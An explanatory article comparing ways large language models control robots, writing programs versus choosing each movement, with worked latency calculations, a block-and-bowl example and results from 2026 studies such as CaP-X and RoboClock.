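# Language models as robot controllers: writing the program compared with choosing each movement

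## What it means for a language model to control a robot

A robot needs a rule for choosing its next action based on what it senses. Roboticists call this rule a policy. Engineers long wrote policies by hand, and later they also trained neural networks on recordings of people steering robots through a task. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now control robots too. Given an instruction in ordinary words and a camera image, such a model can write code that runs the robot, or it can choose the robot's movements itself.

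Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the model to the puppeteer of a robot body. Until recently, he writes, the common view was that language models might help with high-level planning but were too slow, and too poor at judging space, to take full control. Writing in September 2026, he thought newer models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had begun to change that. How far they have changed it depends a good deal on what "control" means, since writing forty lines of code and then doing nothing while they run is a very different job from looking at a new picture after every small move.

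### The layers of control

Robot software usually comes in layers, with slow decisions at the top and fast ones at the bottom. *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* (2018), for instance, divides the game into striking skills such as landing the ball on the table. Below those are paddle control and a planned joint trajectory, and at the bottom a joint-control task picks the torques that move the arm to the next point on that trajectory. For an arm that has to put a block in a bowl, the layers look roughly like this.

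| Layer | What it settles | How often it issues something new |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The block goes in the bowl, and the arm must grasp it first | Once, or again when something goes wrong |
| Skill | One complete motion, such as a grasp | Every few seconds |
| Trajectory | The path of the gripper or joints over time | About 20 to 50 times a second |
| Joint commands | The torque in each motor | About 100 to 1,000 times a second |

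Engineers give these rates in hertz (Hz), meaning times per second, and call them control rates. The bottom row belongs to the low-level controller, a small fast loop that turns a target position or speed into motor commands. A common version fits on one line, here as it appears in *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020):

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × measured joint speed

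The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second like a damper that keeps it from overshooting. The constants Kp and Kd set the spring's stiffness and the damper's strength. On that humanoid, an upper layer chose new target joint angles at 25 Hz while the formula ran at 500 Hz, so the formula ran twenty times for each target.

The fast loop matters because no plan matches the real machine exactly. *Unified Multi-Rate Control* (2020) describes a two-wheeled, Segway-like robot with a 20 Hz planner above an 800 Hz low-level controller. In a test without the low-level controller, the robot strayed from its planned trajectory until the error left the range defined as safe.

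Language models cannot answer fast enough to run a robot arm's control loop directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models ran at 0.2 to 0.4 Hz in July 2026, or one answer every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. The research arm described in Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* takes new values at 1,000 Hz, so thousands of control cycles pass between answers. Whatever the model's role, a low-level controller therefore normally runs below it and tracks the plan without changing it. If the model sends a target two centimetres below the table top, the arm will press on the table until a force limit or a safety check stops it.

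### Three ways to divide the decisions

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, sort the methods by where control returns to the model.

- Under direct control, the model chooses each movement after seeing the result of the last one.
- Under program control, the model writes code, and while that code runs the code decides what the robot does. The code calls ready-made functions, or primitives, such as "find the cup" or "move the gripper here".
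- Under tool-by-tool control, the model picks a ready-made program for one complete motion, sees the outcome, and picks the next. One such call in their system covers approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat. On a real two-armed robot, local software streams the intermediate positions at 50 Hz, with no model call in between.

In the extreme form of program control, the model writes a frozen program, which nobody changes any more and which runs on new scenes without the model. In a loose form, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code over many steps) writes a new program each time it looks at the scene.

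Other papers classify the approaches differently. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) groups tools and generated code together as "tool/code-as-policy" and contrasts them with the model acting as the policy. *ALRM* (2026) describes a single system with one mode for writing code and another for calling tools.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates two choices that the usual names don't distinguish. The first is what a single command covers, which can be joint angles, a small relative move, a fixed step, a gripper pose, a point in the image, or a whole skill such as picking something up. The second is whether the model issues one command per reply or combines several in a Python program. In this scheme, a skill is an operation someone prepared in advance, and a program is a combination the model writes during the task. A program can call skills.

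Tests in simulation in November 2026 show that the line between writing a program and choosing each movement is not sharp. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 3.3 actions per program, and 54% of its programs observed the scene again after acting. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, averaged 0.9 actions per program. A program with only one movement is direct control, even though it is written in Python. Counting the movements between consecutive replies from the model helps show which kind of control a system uses.

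### Where program control came from

People have written programs for robots for as long as robots have existed. The idea that a language model could write them from a spoken or typed request took its present form in September 2022 with *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which a group at Google used OpenAI's Codex to write the programs. Codex could only continue a piece of text, so the researchers had to give it text whose sensible continuation would be a robot program.

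Each prompt opened with hints, mostly import lines listing the functions the model could call. One function returned the position of an object. Another, `put_first_on_second`, picked up one object and placed it on another or at a given point. Examples followed the hints, each consisting of an instruction written as a code comment and the code that carries it out. The new instruction came last, as another comment, and Codex wrote the code for it.

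One of these prompts held only two examples: putting a gray block on a gray bowl, and moving a purple bowl 0.3 units to the left. When the instruction was to move a red block "a bit to the right", Codex wrote code that looked up the block's position, shifted it 0.1 units to the right, and passed the result to the placing function. The prompt had no example of moving something right or of using a shorter distance. Another instruction was to move the block right 5 cm at a time for as long as it was to the left of a bowl. Codex wrote a while loop, though the prompt didn't contain one.

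That loop is the important step. Its condition calls a perception function and its body calls a motion function. On each pass, Python compares the updated positions and either continues or stops, without calling the language model again. Earlier systems had mostly used language models to list steps in words, and each step needed a matching skill that engineers had already trained. In this system, the model could combine perception and motion in ways nobody had prepared. If the model's code called a function that did not exist, a second prompt had the model write it.

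Liang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated table with ten blocks and ten bowls, running 50 trials per task. On instructions and objects that were new to the system, programs from Codex succeeded in 80% of multi-step tasks and 62% of tasks that needed spatial reasoning. CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, scored about zero on both. On spatial tasks that CLIPort had trained for, it did better than the programs, 97% to 89%. These figures mostly measure how well the model interpreted instructions and did arithmetic, because a ready-made routine handled the picking and placing. The group also showed the method on real robots but gave no success rates for them.

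Codex received no feedback on what its program had done, and the researchers could not tell in advance whether a program was correct. Coding agents in 2026 do receive feedback, and they rewrite their code in response. But according to *CaP-X* (2026), most work on coding agents for robots still relies on high-level functions that people design.

### Direct control, "end-to-end" and the level of command

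In robotics, "end-to-end" usually describes a network trained to map camera images to actions. Liang and colleagues used it that way in 2022 and complained about how much robot data such training takes. The best-known current examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are trained on robot demonstrations to map images and an instruction to motions. An "end-to-end LLM agent", by contrast, means a general-purpose language model that acts as the policy, which is direct control.

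*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as controlling a robot if no learned policy stands between the two and the model's weights stay fixed, with no fine-tuning on robot data for the evaluation. The definition allows geometric calculations, so these "end-to-end" systems still have a fair amount of software between the model and the motors, and sometimes between the camera and the model too. Zhang and colleagues point out that an early direct-control result from 2024, in which GPT-4 generated dense gripper paths, depended on separate networks to find the objects.

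Direct control also leaves open what counts as a movement. The Franka arm accepts torques, positions or velocities for each joint, and poses or velocities for the hand. According to Franka, if a user sends only a motion, one of the robot's internal controllers works out how to follow it. A model gets less help from these controllers when it sends lower-level commands, such as torques.

Torque is the lowest level of control, where the model must continually do the work of the spring-and-damper controller itself. Berman and colleagues tried this with simulated legged robots. They had to pause the simulator while the model generated each command, because balancing in real time would need about 83 commands per second.

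With joint targets, the model outputs an angle for each joint and the low-level controller moves the joints to those angles. The model still has to work out which angles put the gripper over the block, which is awkward arithmetic for an arm with six or seven joints.

A model that chooses gripper poses doesn't have to do that arithmetic. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes one such action. For each arm of a real two-armed robot, the model submits seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. Software then calculates joint angles that would put the gripper in that pose, which is called solving the inverse kinematics. Before anything moves, one check trims the result to what the hardware can do, and another caps how far an arm may travel in a single action.

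In one test, a capable model did about as well with joint angles as with gripper poses. Wu and colleagues tried both in November 2026 with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, on 20 simulated tasks with three episodes (single attempts) each. Astra succeeded in 43% to 48% of episodes, depending on the format. That difference is three episodes out of sixty, which is too small to rank the formats. The joint formats took longer, at 12 to 14 minutes compared with about 9, because Astra gave joint angles directly in only about 30% of cases and often wrote its own code to compute them from a gripper pose.

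### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Robot control by language models is often called "zero-shot", which can mean that the model had no robot training data for the task, no demonstrations, or no practice attempts. A result may be zero-shot in one sense but not another.

Zhang and colleagues' second rule excludes fine-tuning for their evaluation, but it cannot exclude robot footage that OpenAI may have put into Astra's original training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

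Giving a model demonstrations in its prompt is separate from training it on robots. Code as Policies did no robot training but put example programs in the prompt. Jacky Liang, its first author, called this "few-shot prompting and zero-shot training" in Last Week in AI's *Robots That Write Their Own Code*. Zhang and colleagues included no demonstrations in their main runs, but the model received a description of each task and its scoring stages. When they added one demonstration in a side experiment on 340 matched scenes, overall success fell.

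Practice is the easiest kind of help to overlook, especially with code, since a coding agent can run a program, see it fail and fix it. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, only a few models balanced the robot robustly on a first attempt, and on simple control problems most of the gains of newer Claude models came on retries. Ge and colleagues also used no robot training data, so their work was zero-shot in that sense, but it did benefit from practice, because an agent had revised their tools after trial runs, before they froze the tools for the scored episodes.

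### One task, two controllers

Suppose an arm with a two-finger gripper faces a table with a red block and a bowl, and someone types "put the red block in the bowl". This example is invented, but its functions resemble those in real systems. Under program control, the model might write the following program and then stop.

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    block = find("red block")
    move_gripper(above(block))
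    move_gripper(block)
    close_gripper()
    move_gripper(above(block))
    if gripper_width() > 0.01:    # metres: the fingers hold something
        bowl = find("bowl")
        move_gripper(above(bowl))
        open_gripper()
        break
    open_gripper()
```

The model made all its decisions before the arm moved: the order of the steps, the limit of three tries, and the rule that a gap of more than one centimetre between the fingers means a successful grasp. Once the program starts, `find` locates the red block in the image, normally with a separate vision network. The `if` line determines whether to try again, and inverse kinematics and the low-level controller determine how the joints turn. The program runs in closed loop, meaning it corrects itself from fresh sensor readings, but only at the points where the model wrote a check. Without the `if` and the loop it would run open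 loop, and after a failed grasp it would carry the empty gripper to the bowl without detecting the error.

Under direct control, the model gets a picture and the gripper's current pose and outputs a single action, without writing a program. A run could go like this:

1. The model locates the block in the image and sends a pose ten centimetres above it.
2. The new picture shows the gripper slightly too far right. The model decides to correct this and go down in the same action.
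3. The model decides the fingers are around the block and closes them.
4. The model lifts the gripper, to see whether the block comes along.
5. The block has come along, in the model's judgement, so it sends a pose above the bowl.
6. The model opens the gripper.
7. The model looks at the last picture, judges that the block is in the bowl, and declares the task done.

The same inverse kinematics and low-level controller carry out each motion, but the model chooses every motion and decides when to stop. This takes seven replies, compared with one for the program, and the arm waits for each of them. Ge and colleagues cite an average time of 2.5 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on a comparable block-placement task.

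If the block slips out of the fingers on the way to the bowl, the program opens an empty gripper over the bowl and ends normally, because it has already passed its only check. A model that controls the arm directly gets a picture after that move and can go back for the block if it notices the drop. Under tool-by-tool control, the model would have called `pick("red block")`, looked at the scene, and then called `place("bowl")`. It can't react while the arm is moving either, because the code inside `place` controls the arm until the motion ends. But it sees the scene afterwards and can decide to pick up the block again.

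## Working out how much delay the task allows

In the block-and-bowl example, the arm waits for the model seven times under direct control and once under program control. How much the extra waiting matters depends on how long each wait lasts and what happens around the robot during it. An engineer can estimate both before connecting a model to an arm.

### Where the seconds go

Latency is the time between a sensor reading and the action based on it. With a language model in between, it is a sum:

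latency = taking and sending the images + reading the input + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ tokens per second + passing on the command

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. If the model runs in a data centre, the network adds time in both directions.

Taking the picture adds very little delay. *GIVE* (2026) describes a system that lets a VLA follow a person's pointing gestures, and reports how long each step took on a real robot. Capturing the image, finding the hand and computing where the finger pointed took about 7 milliseconds in total, while one query to Google's Gemini over the internet took 4.65 seconds, give or take 1.4.

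Language models spend most of a call writing the answer. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed six models with downloadable weights in November 2026, using the same eight graphics processors. The first token arrived after 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and the whole answer took 2.3 to 5.9 seconds, so reading the images and the prompt took at most about a tenth of the delay. Multiplying the remaining time by each model's speed gives around 1,150 tokens per answer for all six, even though the researchers had set the models to think briefly. Most of that text was presumably reasoning, since an answer contained only one to four tool calls, which don't need that many tokens. The delays differed mainly because the models wrote at different speeds, from 212 to 562 tokens per second. These speeds already include a gain of 1.5 to 2.9 times from speculative decoding, in which a small helper model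 drafts tokens and the main model checks them.

As a model reasons more, reasoning soon becomes the largest source of delay. From the logs of their July 2026 tests, Berman and colleagues estimate that a text-only turn without reasoning takes 2 to 8 seconds, and a turn with one or two images takes 5 to 15 seconds. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 usually took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes up to three minutes. These are rough figures from shared servers whose speed changed with the load.

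A latency figure therefore describes a whole set-up. In *GIVE*, a VLA called π0.5 needed 3.4 seconds to produce its next motions. *Z-sight* (2026) reports 0.12 seconds for the same network on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. The two tests may not have timed exactly the same span, but a 28-fold difference is a good reason not to rely on a delay reported in another paper.

### From one answer to a whole episode

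If the robot stands still while the model thinks, then

episode time = number of decisions × (thinking + observing + moving)

Suppose each of the seven replies takes 8 seconds of thinking, half a second for new pictures and 2 seconds of motion. The episode lasts 73.5 seconds, and the arm moves for 14 of them. Doubling the model's thinking speed would cut the total to 45.5 seconds, while doubling the arm's speed would cut it only to 66.5. If the model instead spends 20 seconds writing a single program, the episode lasts 34.5 seconds, including half a second for pictures and the same 14 seconds of motion. Making fewer decisions saves more time here than making each one twice as fast, even though the one remaining decision takes two and a half times as long.

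Computing can take up a much larger share of real episodes than this. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by NVIDIA in which a language model's computing took up as much as 97.8% of the time, so that 5.2 seconds of motion took nearly four minutes to complete. On their own simulated tasks, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the slowest of the six models, spent 78% of an average 285-second episode computing, while π0.5 spent 9% of a 70-second one.

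*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) includes hour-long timelines of GPT-6 Astra controlling a robot. The robot moved for 2 minutes and 40 seconds under direct control, and for about 9 minutes when Astra worked through a harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and limits) and guided the motion instead of reasoning about each raw action. These figures come from a single run of each method. More motion also did not mean better work. In a separate pick-and-place test, Astra succeeded in 10 of 20 trials with the harness and in 13 of 20 under direct control.

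In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately reduced the number of decisions the language model made. A trained policy moved a simulated arm in chunks, which are short sequences of actions predicted together. The system called Claude Opus 5.5 only after the first three chunks and then after every fourth. Each call took about 8 seconds, during which the robot held still. The researchers had added a hidden offset to every motion command. The policy could seldom cope with the offset alone, but Opus could diagnose it. The median successful episode took 55 seconds, compared with 2.3 minutes when Opus controlled the arm by itself through code and 2.1 minutes when Astra did.

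In the same test, the combined system's advantage depended on the time available. Within one minute, it had solved 53% of the episodes, while neither model alone had solved more than 1%. Within five minutes, it had solved 86% and Astra alone had solved 81%, so the difference in speed hardly affects the result for a user who can wait that long.

An engineer has to measure each term of the formula separately to know which one to reduce. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, June 2026) measured them separately on a real arm that learned to twist open a bottle cap and to pour. Gemini 3 Flash planned a series of short motions, and a VLA carried out the ones it knew. For a missing motion, such as the twist, Gemini chose an axis and an angle, and a simple controller turned the gripper to match. After 20 successful examples, the researchers retrained the VLA on them, and the twist no longer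 needed a call to Gemini.

They separately recorded the time spent on model calls, the time the robot spent moving and the total time elapsed. Collecting the 20 examples took 23 attempts at 104 seconds each for twisting, and 31 attempts at 165 seconds each for pouring. They then split the time of the 25 test runs per skill into "thinking" and "execution", and did the same for CaP-X, in which a language model composes the motions anew in each run. The retrained VLA needed much less total time on both skills because the robot no longer had to wait for model calls before moving. It also succeeded more often, in 92% of twisting runs and 96% of pouring runs, compared with 32% and 16% for CaP-X. However, it first required human demonstrations, practice runs and retraining.

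### How fast things go wrong

Episode time matters to whoever is waiting for the result. A robot that can fall over has a much stricter limit, and a simple model shows roughly where it lies. An inverted pendulum is a weight on top of a stick that pivots at its foot, and a standing robot behaves somewhat like one. The further the stick leans, the harder gravity pulls it over, so a small tilt grows exponentially:

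tilt after t seconds = starting tilt × e^(t ÷ T), with T = √(length ÷ gravitational acceleration)

For a stick of 1 metre, the time constant T is about 0.32 seconds. The tilt grows by about 4% in 12 milliseconds and about 2,500-fold in 2.5 seconds, enough to turn a lean of a hundredth of a degree into one of 25 degrees. The formula describes a stick that is already falling. A stick that starts at rest tilts about half as far in 2.5 seconds, but it is also falling by then.

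Rearranged, the formula gives the delay a robot can afford:

allowed delay = T × ln(largest tilt it can still correct ÷ smallest tilt it can detect)

If the robot can recover from a tilt of 5 degrees and its sensors can detect half a degree, the allowed delay is 0.74 seconds. This estimate is generous because it assumes one perfect correction, while a real correction leaves an error that starts growing again. The allowed delay grows with the logarithm of sensor precision, so a sensor ten times as fine adds only another 0.74 seconds. A stick four times as long only doubles the allowed delay.

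A robot with a steady gait, by contrast, keeps walking while the model computes its answer. At 0.5 metres per second, it covers 1.25 metres during a delay of 2.5 seconds and 2.5 metres during a delay of 5 seconds. If someone puts a box on the floor a metre ahead just after the camera takes its picture, the robot reaches the box before the model's answer arrives, and that answer won't account for the box because the picture doesn't show it.

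Berman and colleagues estimate that legged robots need 83 commands per second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Their models of July 2026 ran at 0.2 to 0.4 Hz, roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. The models measured in November 2026 were still too slow. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the shortest delay among them, for a model trained to write out robot actions without reasoning first.

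| Model | Source and month | Seconds per answer | Times longer than 12 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, no reasoning | Berman and colleagues, July 2026 | 2.5–5 | 200–400 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Zhao and colleagues, November 2026 | 2.3 | 190 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Zhao and colleagues, November 2026 | 5.9 | 490 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Zhang, Jin and colleagues, November 2026 | 8.2 | 680 |
| Model trained to output actions | *A Glimpse of Training VLMs*, November 2026 | 1.7 | 140 |

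The rows differ in hardware, in the images the models received and in how much they reasoned, so the table can't be used to rank the models. A controller also doesn't always need to run at 83 Hz. The trained humanoid controller from 2020 described earlier chose its joint targets at only 25 Hz, with a faster formula running below it. But 25 Hz is about 60 to 125 times the rate of the July models, and even the pendulum's generous 0.74 seconds is shorter than every delay in the table.

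### Tasks that can wait

Most robot arms are unlikely to fall over. An arm bolted to a table stays where it is while the model generates a response, and so does the block it is about to pick up. Berman and colleagues therefore let the simulator run during that time in their arm tests, but not in their legged-robot tests. They already consider it plausible for a language model to control a stationary arm in laboratory automation and light manufacturing.

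Rivière and Denain (2026) argue more broadly that slowness is tolerable. *Where Autonomy Works*, their February 2026 review of industrial, household and navigation robots for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. But a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while its owner is out. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle to deployment is transfer rather than speed. Transfer is the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining.

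Longer working hours make up for only some of a robot's slowness. A robot that works twenty hours to a person's eight can be 2.5 times slower and still do as much work, but the reported slowdowns are larger than that. In the extreme case in NVIDIA's study, the episode took about 45 times as long as its motion, and no working day is long enough to make up for that. A robot that slow is worth using only where its time is cheap and nobody needs the result soon.

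Language models are comparatively good at transferring to new tasks, though. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 45 of their 60 tasks, and it solved none of the other 15. GPT-6 Astra, without any robot training for the tests, completed 22.8% of episodes across all 60 tasks when the time it took was not counted. If Rivière and Denain are right about the bottleneck, a slow model that can attempt a new task may be more useful than a fast one that can't.

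Some tasks for a fixed arm do have a deadline, which determines the allowed delay. In one RoboClock task, a warning light signals a motor fault at a random moment, and the robot has 3 seconds to press the emergency stop. A scripted controller with perfect information needed about 2 seconds. That leaves about one second for perceiving and deciding, less than any model in the table needs.

Delay is easier to handle when the schedule is known. Another task requires the robot to lift a reel of film out of a chemical bath after 12 seconds, with 4 seconds of tolerance at the easiest level. A model that takes 5 seconds to answer can do this by planning the lift in advance. If work arrives at a steady rate, such as a ball every 12 seconds, the model's response and the robot's movement together must take less than 12 seconds per ball on average. Zhao and colleagues also cite a survey of 800 industry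 leaders, more than three quarters of whom called latency below 100 milliseconds essential for critical robot applications. That view concerns only critical applications, so an arm sorting samples overnight could still be slow.

### What the remedies cost

VLAs hide much of their delay by sending many actions at once. The model in *Z-sight* computes 30 actions in 0.11 seconds, enough for 3 seconds of motion at 10 Hz. How long the robot stands still depends on the proportion between the two:

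share of time waiting = latency ÷ (latency + motion per answer)

In *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), a robot controlled at 20 Hz executes eight steps and then pauses for three while π0.5 computes for 150 milliseconds, so it spends 27% of its time waiting. If a language model took 5 seconds per answer, each answer would have to cover about 13 seconds of motion to keep the robot waiting no more than 27% of the time.

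The robot pays for this in reaction time. Under the timing rules of Zhao and colleagues, the robot takes its next picture only after it has finished the last set of actions. If something happens just after a picture, the robot carries on to the end of the motion, takes a new picture and then waits for the model again:

slowest reaction = 2 × latency + motion per answer

With 5 seconds of latency and 13 seconds of motion, the worst-case delay is 23 seconds. The humanoid model *ω-0* (2026) limits this kind of delay by predicting 25 actions, executing eight and discarding the rest once it has a new picture. This adds little waiting when a pass takes 0.14 seconds, but a language model would take another 5 seconds for each new prediction.

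A robot spends less time waiting if the model computes its next answer while the robot moves, even if the model is no faster. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs*, the robot needs 1.69 seconds of computing for 2.66 seconds of motion. The software holds back the last steps of one answer and runs them while the model works on the next. It also gives those steps to the model as the beginning of its new answer, so that the model continues from where the arm will be. This cut the share of time spent waiting from 35.0% to 6.9% with no loss of success. In ACAP, a system described in *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), overlapping the reasoning with other work saved more time than moving several parts of the robot at once.

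Overlapping is difficult because the plan starts from a picture that is already old. *Same Path, Less Time* points out that the software must track how much of the plan the robot has already carried out, or the robot will repeat or skip part of the motion. With longer delays, the scene itself may change. *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey from November 2026, reports that calls to models such as Astra take tens of seconds, so the plan describes a scene that no longer exists by the time the arm moves. This matters little on a table that nobody else touches, but it can ruin the grasp beside a conveyor belt.

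A robot's safe speed is the distance it may travel on old information divided by the model's latency. If a walking robot may cover 10 centimetres this way and the model needs 5 seconds, the robot can walk at most 2 centimetres per second, and a 10-metre corridor takes more than eight minutes. A robot that can stand without the model's help can also stop completely while it waits for each answer. Slowing down or stopping doesn't help with balance, because gravity sets the pendulum's time constant whatever the robot is trying to do.

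Smaller models and models that reason less make each decision faster. *DIRECT* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on planning for robot tasks. The version that reasoned first did better on average, but on 44% of tasks the version that answered immediately did as well or better while taking less than 2% as long. If a system could identify those tasks in advance, it could cut its average thinking time by about 43% with no loss in performance. It usually can't, and a wrong guess leads to a failed attempt. *Towards Agentic Robots* suggests a cautious version, in which the system uses light monitoring while a familiar sequence goes to plan and calls the large model when an obstacle appears or an action fails.

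Fast answers are useful only if they are good. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with the clock stopped, the quickest model, Qwen3.5-4B, completed 4.3% of episodes, less than a fifth of Astra's rate. When they simulated different writing speeds for Astra, its success rate with the clock running rose from 5.7% at 35 tokens per second to 18.0% at 3,000, with little gain beyond about 1,000. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's success rate stayed near zero at every speed, so delay was not what limited it.

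The last remedy is to move the fast loop into code, as in the block-and-bowl program. Berman and colleagues found that several models could write a Python controller that balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, though none could have sent the individual commands in real time. Such a program still cannot handle events the model did not anticipate, such as the block slipping on the way to the bowl.

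A much smaller piece of code can be enough. RoboClock's tools let the model attach a trigger to a motion, so that the robot holds still until a chosen patch of the camera image changes and then moves. One task asks the robot to close a tap when a liquid turns pale pink. In one run with Claude Opus 5.5, the trigger fired on time but the gripper missed the lever.

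## Having the model write the control program

A coding agent may rewrite a robot program dozens of times, using the result of each run, so a failed first attempt can still lead to a working program.

### The write-run-revise loop

1. An engineer describes the robot's functions to the model: the name of each function, its arguments and what it returns, with units and array sizes, and often a line of example code.
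2. The model gets the task, usually as a single sentence, and writes a program that calls those functions.
3. The harness runs the program on a real or simulated robot.
4. The harness sends back the outcome. This can be the text the program printed, error messages, a new picture or a success signal.
5. The model either declares the task finished or writes a new program, which takes the loop back to step 3.

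A program can print its own intermediate results, so the model partly controls how much it learns in step 4. In one simulated run in *CaP-X*, the printout showed that the planned grasp point for a red cube was about 10 centimetres from the robot's base, while the cube was about 70 centimetres away. The model concluded that the grasp planner's result was wrong, and its next program ignored any grasp point within 20 centimetres of the base and used the cube's measured position instead. A person can also describe what happened. On a real robot, someone typed that it had "grasped the apple too high", and the revised program picked up the apple.

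Loops differ in whether the scene is reset between attempts. In simulation the harness can reset it, so a failed attempt wastes only time and the agent is in effect practising. On a real table, the next program has to start from whatever state the last one left. The *CaP-X* tests never reset the scene during an episode. A loop's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and whether the scene was reset between them.

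### A program that checks its own work

The earlier block-and-bowl program checked a grasp by the gap between the fingers. A program can also check with a camera. The program below is simplified from one that an agent in *CaP-X* wrote after its first grasp of a red cube failed.

```python
def height_of(name):
    image, depth, camera = get_observation()
    outlines = segment(image, name)        # regions that match the name
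    if not outlines:
        return None
    best = max(outlines, key=lambda o: o.score)
    return to_world(best, depth, camera).z  # metres above the table

for attempt in range(3):
    pick("red cube")
    z = height_of("red cube")
    print("attempt", attempt, "height", z)
    if z is not None and z > 0.15:
        break
    open_gripper()
    move_home()    # also clears the camera's view
```

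If the fingers miss, the cube stays on the table, the measured height is a few centimetres, and the program tries again. `pick` looks for the cube again on each attempt, so it doesn't matter if the cube has been nudged. If all three attempts fail, the model can tell from the printed heights whether the cube never left the table or the camera never found it.

Other failures get past the check, and some come from the check itself:

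- If the gripper hides the cube from the camera, `height_of` returns nothing, and the program opens the fingers and drops a cube it was holding.
- If the vision network outlines the wrong object, the program lifts that object, measures its height and stops, satisfied. This happens in practice. In one set of *CaP-X* tests, the network often outlined a can of tomato sauce when the program asked for alphabet soup.
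- If the arm knocks over a neighbouring object, no line of the program measures it.
- The 15-centimetre threshold assumes that the table top is at height zero. On a platform 20 centimetres high, every cube counts as lifted.

A crash is easier to deal with than any of these, because the error message goes straight back to the model.

### How much each function should do

The call `pick("red cube")` replaces many steps. Without it, the model's program has to fetch an image, outline the cube, ask a grasp-planning network for candidate grasps, convert them from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, and discard those that approach from the side. Then it has to solve the inverse kinematics for a point above the cube and again for the grasp itself. Any of these steps can go wrong. The drawback of `pick` is that whoever wrote it decided how the robot picks things up, and the model can't change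 that.

*CaP-X*, from March 2026, measures this trade-off. Its framework contains 187 simulated tasks: 7 from Robosuite, 130 from LIBERO-PRO and 50 from BEHAVIOR. It compares levels of function only on the Robosuite tasks, which are lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, and two tasks for a pair of arms. The paper tested twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several with downloadable weights, with 100 episodes per task at each level. The models had no demonstrations and no practice on the tasks. At the four levels below, each model wrote one program per episode and could not revise it. The times are for Gemini 3 Pro writing a cube-stacking program.

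| Level | Functions the model can call | Where object positions come from | Time to write the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Ready-made, such as one call for a grasp pose | Exact, from the simulator | 6.8 s |
| S2 | The same | Vision networks | 9.6 s |
| S3 | Basic steps such as segmentation and inverse kinematics, with usage examples | Vision networks | 23.8 s |
| S4 | The same basic steps, without the examples | Vision networks | not given |

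Averaged over the models, success fell at every step from S1 to S4. The drop from S1 to S2 comes from vision errors, since the functions are the same in both. After S2, part of the loss came from programs that crashed, but many others ran to the end and did the wrong thing. Almost every model did better with a few usage examples, which take little effort to write.

Basic functions do allow behaviour that a ready-made function would rule out. For the spill, a model wrote a program in which one network points at the "brown spill" and a second outlines the region around that point. If this fails, the program searches for "stain" and then "brown liquid". When a real robot had to press a lift button while standing at an angle to the wall, the generated program fitted a plane to the wall's depth readings to find which direction to push.

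The researchers conclude that a general agent should be tested with basic functions, because success with elaborate ones may reflect the skill of the people who wrote them. An engineer automating a single job has less reason to avoid elaborate functions. If the robot will only pick up boxes, a well-tested `pick` function is safer than forty new lines of geometry code from the model.

### What to send back after a run

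*CaP-X* then let the models revise their programs and compared three kinds of feedback. Returning only printed text and error messages raised success for most models. Adding the current camera image to the conversation gave worse results than text alone. The best results came from having a second vision-language model compare images from before and after each program ran, then write down what had changed and whether the task looked complete.

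One proposed explanation is that models rarely train on code and pictures of physical events together, and so fail to connect the two while writing a program. The test doesn't settle this, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions for every coding model, and some of the weaker models may have done better only because it interprets images more accurately than they do. All twelve models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra choose movements directly from camera images. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with the model a new controller will use.

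Feedback can make up for missing functions. With basic functions and written descriptions of the changes, Gemini 3 Pro did better than it had with ready-made functions and a single attempt, and about as well as with ready-made functions and the same descriptions. Feedback also makes episodes longer. In cube stacking, a whole episode lasted 20 seconds with one program at level S2, 61 seconds with text feedback and 114 seconds with written descriptions.

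### Generated code against human code

Seven of the *CaP-X* researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote their own programs with the same functions. These succeeded in 88.5% of episodes on average, and no model matched that with a single program. But the researchers had run, debugged and improved their programs. This took less than a day on simple pick-and-place tasks and two to three weeks each on peg insertion and handing an object from one arm to the other.

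A fairer comparison uses CaP-Agent0, the agent the researchers built next, which can revise its programs during the episode. It works with basic functions and gets written descriptions of what has changed. It also has a library of nine helper functions. The researchers extracted these from all twelve models' successful programs for the same seven tasks, so the agent benefited indirectly from practice on those tasks. For each program, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 write three drafts each, and another model call merges the nine drafts into one.

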